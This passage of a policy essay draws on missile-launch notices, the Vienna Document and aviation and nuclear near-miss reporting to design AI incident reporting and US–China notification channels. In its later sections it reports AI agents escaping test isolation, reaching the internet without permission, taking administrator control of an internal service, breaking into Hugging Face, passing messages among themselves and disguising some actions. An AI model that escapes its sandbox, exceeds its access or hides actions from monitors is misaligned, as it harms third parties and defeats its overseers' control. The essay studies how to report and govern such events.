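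A missing notice is a useful warning only if peaceful states nearly always send one and the other side can see the launch. Suppose, for illustration, that one missile launch in 1,000 is the start of an attack, that peaceful states give notice of 99% of their launches, and that an attacker sends a false notice 10% of the time. A launch with notice is then an attack about once in 10,000 cases, and a launch without notice about once in 12. If peaceful states instead failed to give notice 20% of the time, a launch without notice would be an attack only about once in 220 cases.

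### Missile launches

The oldest launch agreement still in use is the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988), in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. The messages pass between two permanently staffed offices, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, without involving either country's leader.

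The United States and the Soviet Union had drafted very similar wording on launch notices for START, a much larger treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals. In mid-May 1988, the United States proposed a separate agreement on the notices, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). The two governments signed it on 31 May, while START took another three years.

The agreement on launch notices has also outlasted larger arms treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, and in June 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia data on the status and location of its missiles and launchers. But Russia's deputy foreign minister said that month that launch notices would continue, China Daily reported. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), a paper from the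 research institute Pacific Forum, said in May that both countries were still sending them. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement among more than 140 states, was also still in effect.

| Agreement | What triggers a notice | How early | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, May 1988 | Launch of a long-range ballistic missile | 24 hours | Date, launch area and impact area |
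| US–Soviet, September 1989 | One major exercise a year involving heavy bombers | 14 days | When the exercise will begin |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | Before launch, with no fixed minimum | Type of rocket, launch window, area and direction |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile | 3 days before a five-day launch window | The launch window |
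| China–Russia, 2009 | Certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch | Details of the planned launch |

The September 1989 agreement has no end date, but either side can leave with 12 months' notice (U.S. Department of Defense, 1989). India and Pakistan also promised to keep test sites and impact areas away from their border. China and Russia extended their agreement for ten years in 2020. China has not joined the Hague Code, but it gave Washington some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction.

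These notices probably last because they give away little that the other side wouldn't soon learn anyway. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a large missile within moments of launch, so the other side would also quickly catch a false or missing notice.

Advance notice can still fail. Norway told Russia and other countries weeks ahead that it would launch a research rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it publicly. The two countries' 2005 notification agreement covers only ballistic missiles, and a state cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch.

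### Rules for accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote separate rules for accidents in June 1989, in an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. It named four activities that could start a fight nobody intended:

- entering the other side's territory by mistake or in an emergency
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces in an area that both have marked for special caution
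- interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could cause harm.

If an incident happened anyway, both sides had to end it quickly and settle it without force, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1990). The agreement also set out radio frequencies and signals so that local commanders could reach each other without waiting for their capitals. It covered only unintentional acts. Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, that it was not meant for cases such as the Korean airliner that a Soviet jet deliberately shot down in 1983.

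An AI agent that escapes from a test and enters a foreign government's network would resemble both the first activity and the fourth. This has come close to happening between allies. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the network had belonged to the Chinese military, officials in Beijing might not have assumed the intrusion was a mistake.

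### The Vienna Document

The most elaborate notice system covers military exercises in Europe and parts of Central Asia. It began in 1975, when states agreed to announce exercises of 25,000 troops or more, according to a history by the 57-member Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Negotiators lowered the threshold to 13,000 in 1986 and to 9,000 in 1992. The current version, the Vienna Document 2011, has three main levels for exercises on land.

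| Size of the exercise | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Give 42 days' notice, with the purpose, dates, area and forces |
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Also invite observers from the other states |
| More than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks | Also hold no more than one in three years, and announce it over a year ahead |

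The first two levels work like the lower levels of a regime for AI. Giving notice is a small burden, so it applies to more exercises. Observers are more intrusive, but they can check whether the notice was true, so they are required when an exercise is large enough to hide preparations for a war.

Russia found two ways around this, one of which was to split an exercise into smaller ones. The troop thresholds apply to each activity under a single operational command, so a state that wants to exercise 36,000 troops can declare three exercises of 12,000 to avoid observers, or five of 7,200 to avoid giving notice. Russia and Belarus said that their Zapad exercise in 2017 involved 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for observers. Western estimates were several times higher.

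The other exception was for snap exercises. A state that orders an exercise without warning its own troops has to notify other states only when the exercise starts, and has to invite observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. The exception makes sense because armies need to test their readiness. But in February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking over Crimea.

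A 2012 parliamentary resolution called for lowering the levels again (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012). In December 2020, 43 states declared they wanted to update the rules. Neither effort succeeded, because changes need the agreement of all 57 members, including Russia.

The last serious test of the Vienna Document came on 10 February 2022, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used it to ask Belarus how many troops, tanks and aircraft were taking part in an exercise with Russia. Russia's ambassador to Belarus replied that the forces were below the level that requires notification. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, and four days later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. Russia has since stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of military data. The Vienna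 Document still exists, but it no longer gives other states a reliable picture of Russian forces.

The notice system cannot fairly be blamed for failing to stop a deliberate invasion. The evasive answer added to the evidence of an attack, although satellite images and intelligence had already shown the build-up. The more useful lesson for AI is that a notice rule should add related training runs together, because a developer could divide one large run into several smaller ones. The EU's guidelines do this by counting all the compute that improves a model. If the rule allows exceptions for urgent work, it should also limit how often a state may use them.

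### What a rival can see of AI

Missile notices work partly because satellites can check them. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that counting algorithms, or working out everything one can do, is much harder than counting missiles. But some AI activities are easier to see than others.

| Activity | What a rival could see without help |
|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The model itself |
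| Building a large data centre | The buildings, power supply and cooling, by satellite |
| A test of hacking agents that reaches foreign networks | Traces in the victims' records |
| A training run | Very little |
| Using a model inside a company or an army | Almost nothing |

A state could announce its ordinary training runs, hide a dangerous one and still look cooperative, because a rival that can't see the run can't tell that a notice is missing. The rival might find out later, if the model was released or an employee talked, but that would give it little warning. Chip records and power meters would help at declared sites, where inspectors could compare them with the notices. Without such checks, I expect notices of training runs would reassure only those already inclined to trust the other side.

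Notices about AI also reveal more than military notices do. A rival learns little from the date of a missile test that it couldn't learn from its own satellites, but notice of an unusually large training run could reveal that it is behind and lead it to speed up. Governments may not have the information to share, because companies do most of the training and neither American federal rules nor Chinese rules currently require a developer to announce a planned run.

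Open-weight releases look like a better subject for a first agreement. A state could promise, say, 14 days' notice before a developer in its territory publishes a model that scores above an agreed level on a hacking test. The other state could check compliance by downloading the model on the day of release and running the test itself. Its companies could also use the notice period to fix their most exposed systems. The main burden would fall on developers, who would have to settle their release dates earlier and trust two governments to keep them secret.

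### Proposals for AI

Most proposals for AI concern communication after something has gone wrong. In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested modelling an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems on the 1972 US–Soviet rules for warships that meet at sea. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) extended the idea to civilian models, on the grounds that prevention may fail and the most advanced ones could also cause a catastrophe. More recent proposals in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* combine a hotline for autonomous AI with a ban on AI in nuclear systems and human control over serious cyberattacks.

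Hotlines and advance notices make each other more useful. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Routine notices would build that habit. Staff who exchange messages every month know that the line works and who is at the other end, which is hard to learn during an emergency.

The existing lines between the two countries show what happens without that habit. Their leaders agreed on a direct telephone link in 1997, and their militaries have had a hotline since 2008. The hotline allows 48 hours for a response, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody picks up, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). When the United States shot down a suspected Chinese spy balloon in 2023, Beijing declined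 a call from the US defence secretary. For AI, 48 hours would be far too long, since the OpenAI agent that got around its isolation in September 2026 was active for only about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The US and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but American officials stressed beforehand that US policy was not up for negotiation, TechCentral reported. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that threaten national security. Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and the dialogue.

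In describing the agreement, the White House refers to "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, while the Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference may be only in naming, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. But if an American official took "SI" to mean only the most advanced models, the two sides would disagree about what to report.

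As of mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical fault as an attack. For missile launches, the 1988 agreement specified who would staff the channel and what had to be reported, but not what either side should do after an alert.

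Neither the United States nor China has promised to announce anything in advance. The closest either has come is Bessent's statement on 10 November that the United States expected the dialogue to lead to an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the agreement did not mention this exchange. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

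Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is closer to a red line than to advance notice, and it is hard to verify because satellite images can show a missile but not who decided to launch it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI rules that day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier.

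That rivalry doesn't rule out a narrow agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on launch notices while they still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. They reached that agreement within weeks because both had already written down what they wanted, which Washington and Beijing have not yet done. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least name the two offices that will answer the line and set a response time in minutes.

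## How aviation and nuclear power report near misses

Regulators can learn of a near miss only after it happens. Airlines and nuclear plants both have organised systems for reporting near misses, and in each industry the American system was set up in response to a disaster that an earlier near miss had foreshadowed.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

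### Reports without names

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can use it to report something that went wrong or nearly did. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA's stated reason, quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, was that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system.

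FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the people who report. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the date on the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the only proof of who filed. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, then alert the FAA and others if a hazard is urgent. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

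The strip becomes useful if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for instance from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. A finding counts even if it carries no penalty, so a pilot can use this protection only about once every five years.

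NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in all. It has issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports.

European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other aviation staff to report any event on an official list, which includes near collisions, within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority, so the authority may not learn of an event for six days. If the employer's analysis reveals a safety risk, the employer must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report, and normally the final results within three months. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes, but this protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or gross disregard of an obvious risk, and criminal law still applies.

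Aviation's worst near misses get a full investigation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, uses "incident" for events that fall short of an accident, including ones that harm nobody. It defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, differing from an accident only in its result. The state where a serious incident happens must investigate it if the aircraft's maximum weight is over 2,250 kg. A dangerous mistake should therefore get much the same scrutiny whether or not it causes an accident.

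### Giving a near miss a number

Annex 13 gives no figure for "high probability". The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calculates a probability for near misses at US nuclear plants, using reports the plants must file. A plant must notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours if a running reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and within eight hours of finding a fault that could have disabled a safety function. The NRC publishes these notices in lists such as *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025). A written report on the causes normally follows within 60 days.

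The accident sequence precursor programme then estimates how likely it was that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had failed. A precursor here is an event, not a capability. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations. The first is for events that challenge the whole plant, such as a loss of outside power. Analysts treat the event and every failure that occurred as certain, leave the remaining equipment and staff with their usual chances of failing, and add up the routes to core damage:

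conditional core damage probability = sum, over all routes, of the chance that everything left on that route fails

The second calculation is for equipment that was broken when nobody happened to need it:

increase in core damage probability = rise in yearly risk × length of the fault in years

In 2024, for example, an emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania was out of action for 96 days. If such a fault raised the yearly chance of core damage by 2 × 10⁻⁵ (an assumed figure), the result would be

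2 × 10⁻⁵ × 96/365 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶

An event is a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, although the threshold can be higher for events that shut a reactor down. An event at 10⁻³ or higher is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

One recent event came close to that upper level. On 10 August 2020, a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the electricity grid, and its reactor shut down automatically. The owner reported this to the NRC the same day (Cha, 2020). Fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so the plant still needed power for cooling. Both emergency diesel generators started, and the core was not damaged. Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, estimated the chance of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250.

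Much of the plant's protection came from portable backup equipment. Without it, the chance would have been nearly 1%, according to a comment by the physicist Edwin Lyman that Beyond Nuclear's *Fukushima 10 years later* quotes. If we round that up to 1% and treat the portable equipment as a single last barrier, the analysis must have given it about an 8% chance of failing:

0.01 × 0.08 = 8 × 10⁻⁴

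At 10%, the event would have been a significant precursor. The exact rating therefore depends on a judgment about equipment that plants have rarely used in real emergencies, but the event would not have looked trivial at any plausible value.

The rating was useful partly because nobody had done anything wrong. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* notes that the emergency systems kept working and that inspectors found no violation, so there was no finding to change the plant's place in the NRC's action matrix. The NRC sent the lessons to other plants in an information notice. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, says the agency looked closely at the risk only after one of its staff objected.

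The calculation also prevents dramatic events from getting all the attention. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and the reactor shut down. The chance of core damage was about 6 × 10⁻⁶, below the threshold for shutdowns at that plant, so the fire didn't count as a precursor. In October, a diesel generator at the same plant failed during a routine test, and it had been inoperable for perhaps 94 days. That failure was preliminarily rated a precursor.

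*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for the year. Nine came from the plants' 165 written reports. The tenth involved the Waterford generator, which the plant had not covered in a written report. Even a compulsory reporting system with decades of practice therefore needs inspectors to check for problems independently.

### Davis-Besse, 1977

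According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the precursor programme began in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the plant's cooling system stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. Because of a misleading gauge, the operators believed the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

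Most of this had already happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, the same type of valve opened and closed nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The operators also cut the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes they understood the problem and stopped the leak.

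Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised the danger and, in memos in November 1977 and February 1978, proposed telling every plant with one of the company's reactors to keep the emergency water running. The second memo warned that the same event at full power might well have damaged the core. Another department raised a technical question about the proposed instructions, nobody settled it for months, and they had still not gone out when the accident happened. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had also been raising concerns about Davis-Besse, and finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

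Nobody had concealed the near miss, and the right people had largely understood it, but no one at the manufacturer or the NRC had a deadline for deciding what to do about it.

The precursor programme later rated the 1977 Davis-Besse event at 10⁻³, the lowest rating a significant precursor can have. The NRC's list gives a loss of cooling at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978 a rating of 3 × 10⁻¹, which is 300 times as high. Yet the Davis-Besse event revealed the mistake that operators would repeat at Three Mile Island. The rating measures how close a plant came to disaster, which is a good basis for deciding how urgently to respond. But it is a poor guide to how much other plants could learn from an event, so a regulator also needs to ask whether the same thing could happen elsewhere under worse conditions.

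### Reagan National, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate aviation, found that the helicopter route passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit along the river's eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and even closer if it flew farther from the shore.

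The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports how often helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other between October 2021 and December 2024, when 944,179 commercial flights arrived or departed.

| Closer than | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1 in 62 flights |
| 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
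| 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 1 in 11,100 |

The headline figure of 15,214 probably exaggerates the danger, because it comes from radar data, which can't show whether the pilots were keeping apart by sight, as the rules allowed. The 85 closest passes, about two a month, are harder to justify.

People reported very few of these events. The FAA defines a near midair collision as one in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew reports a collision hazard. Another radar system recorded 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two of the helicopter routes, or about 67 a year. The FAA's database of reported near midair collisions had only 30 entries for the area in 34 years, fewer than one a year. The periods differ, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The Army's system contained no near misses there. Reporting is much better when the event leaves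 physical evidence. The longer version of Wei and Heim's (2025) paper on incident reporting cites an estimate that 91% of commercial aircraft's collisions with birds and other wildlife reach the FAA's systems.

The reports that did come in were informative. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, an airline pilot told ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below on the approach and that controllers had given no warning. The pilot suggested timing approaches so that airplanes and helicopters would not cross paths. In a presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) found that other reports described helicopters flying too high and poor communication with controllers, both of which matched the circumstances of the accident.

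The most obvious warning statistic made the risk near Reagan National Airport look lower than it was. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is on a collision course. Flights near the airport received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system does not issue them below about 900 feet, where the helicopter route crossed the approach. Analysts who relied on these alerts noticed some risk near two bridges a few miles away but could not see the greater risk at the crossing.

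Radar data could have revealed the pattern, but nobody routinely combined the data for analysis. Close encounters also had no standard definition, and Price notes that early and later estimates of their number conflicted. The airline and the pilots' and controllers' unions all told investigators that they had not identified an unusual collision risk there. In 2022, the FAA introduced a process for studying such patterns, but withdrew it for revision after three months.

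A working group on helicopter traffic had noticed the danger without this data and proposed changes to the route, which the FAA did not adopt. Price also found that air traffic staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. The NTSB's statement of the accident's probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the FAA could have used the data "any time", FlightGlobal reported. On 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts.

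### Whether reporting prevents accidents

The evidence that near-miss reporting improves safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented by its Aviation Safety Reporting System "unknowable". It can, however, trace particular changes back to reports, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation among airline crews during critical parts of a flight. Such examples show that reports have led to sensible rules, but they don't measure how many lives those rules have saved.

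The nuclear record is more encouraging. The NRC's list has 12 significant precursors in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and only one since, at Davis-Besse in 2002. One would expect this decline if plants were learning from near misses, but they also improved their training, equipment and procedures after Three Mile Island, and the list can't show how much each contributed.

The best measurement of reporting's effects comes from research on US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites this research, which found that the laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies became more careful when they knew they would have to disclose breaches. However, these laws compelled companies to report harm to officials who could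 punish them, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of confidential near-miss reporting.

The number of reports is also a bad measure of safety. When a charter-aviation programme received fewer reports of rule violations in 2025, its organisers warned that the cause might be lower participation (AIN, 2025). ACSF (2026), the foundation behind the programme, later concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much the risk had changed. A regulator that rewards falling numbers may discourage reporting without reducing near misses.

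Many safety managers have assumed a fixed ratio of minor events to major ones. In 1931 the American insurance official Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Wei and Heim repeat an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the ratio were fixed, preventing any 300 minor events would prevent about one major one.

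There are good reasons to doubt this. Heinrich's original records have not survived, so nobody can check the figures. The ratio also depends on what one counts. At Reagan National, there were 85, 210 or 15,214 close approaches before one collision, depending on the distance used to define "close". Minor events also often have different causes from major ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken declining injury rates as a sign of safety, but preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions.

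Of the 74 nuclear precursors between 2015 and 2024, two accounted for about 65% of their total risk, including the one at Duane Arnold. A near miss is most useful as a warning when it shares its cause with the later disaster, as the ones before TWA 514 and Three Mile Island did, and in such cases a single report is enough if someone acts on it.

### What a reporting system needs

Reporting systems need to protect the people who report. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Protection alone does not guarantee participation, though. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

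Someone other than the regulator should analyse the reports. This reassures the people who file them, and Wei and Heim add that a regulator may prefer not to collect reports that make it look bad. The FAA had this conflict of interest at Reagan National, where it had placed the helicopter route itself. But a system designed for learning is poorly suited to punishing companies, and Wei and Heim find that few systems do both well. A regulator probably needs a second, compulsory channel for events that caused serious harm.

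Everyone must use the same definitions, and the definitions must be hard to evade. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then failed to report cases in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. For near misses, a measurable definition such as "within 500 feet" also lets a computer search for events nobody reported.

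Finally, someone must be required to act, and this condition failed most clearly in both cases. Reagan National had protected channels and independent analysts, and the engineers who studied Davis-Besse had already written the solution. The FAA's circular on ASRS provides for corrective action "as necessary" but sets no deadline. US law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer every NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, even if the Secretary rejects it. Those recommendations mostly follow accidents, but an alert about a serious near miss should also get a written answer within the same period.

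## Writing a near-miss reporting duty for AI

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report some events to an authority, and New York will do so from January 2027. These duties mainly cover events that have hurt people or caused serious damage, so a developer can usually keep a near miss to itself.

### What current rules require

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Covers events without harm? |
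|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The same | Perhaps, if a breach does no damage |
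| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases a suitable agency such as the police | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined almost as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and for urgent cases also the police or a safety agency | As in California |
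| OECD definitions | Nothing, because the definitions create no duty | None | None | Yes, as "hazards" |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no harm, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would therefore not require the developer to report the theft unless it led to injury or catastrophic damage.

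New York's deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the period starts as soon as a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could perhaps cover near misses without passing another law.

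The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which lead to harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. Near misses are hazards under these definitions. Governments could use the distinction in a law, but it does not itself require anyone to report anything.

Outsiders can't always tell who has to report. Both state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies rarely publish how many operations they used. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

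No public count exists yet of the reports that developers have filed in California. State lawmakers told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it was unclear whether AI companies were following the law at all. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first annual report by 1 January 2027, and that report will contain only anonymised totals. New York's first report is due a year later.

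### Three ways to define a near miss

The simplest definition of a near miss is a list of named events. American laboratories that work with genetically modified organisms have to report any escape from containment within 24 hours, even if nobody came close to falling ill. The AI equivalent would be an agent escaping its test environment. Staff can apply a list quickly, but it misses any kind of event its drafters didn't foresee.

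A regulator could instead set a threshold probability of harm, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. This would rank events by how close they came to disaster. The NRC knows roughly how often pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for AI safeguards. The OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" requires no calculation, but whoever applies it must still judge whether harm was plausible.

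Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a third definition. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to extreme threats such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. Any later event that weakens one of the case's claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, then finds the model guiding someone through an attack on an electricity substation. The developer would have to report this even if the attack caused no power cut. The filter that failed over a weekend in the running biology example would also be reportable, because the developer's safety case would surely have relied on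 it.

The main advantage of a written list of claims is that the developer does much of the thinking before an incident. Ortega argues that under the OECD's wording, an incident team without a water engineer on call might not know whether an attack on a treatment plant "could plausibly" threaten national security. With a list, the team can check the event against the written claims.

Ortega concedes that the rule rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. To prevent this, the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But deciding whether an event weakens such a broad claim is about as hard as deciding whether it could plausibly lead to harm. The proposal also sets no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. It covers only models already released to the public, although Ortega notes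 that developers could write similar cases for internal use. The rule needs to cover internal use, because both of the main events from 2026 happened partly or wholly inside the companies.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an incident because the agents gained access to five customer datasets, but near misses came before it. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

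| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were probing OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Incident responders, who told the software's maker about the flaw the next day |
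| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a first account | The public |

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after it found the compromised service, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant this was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

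No American law seems to have clearly required a report. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED, in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, wrote that SB 53 covers only events that kill, injure or do catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's text is less clear. It excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one measured hacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI might have had to report this if it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the developer makes that judgment first.

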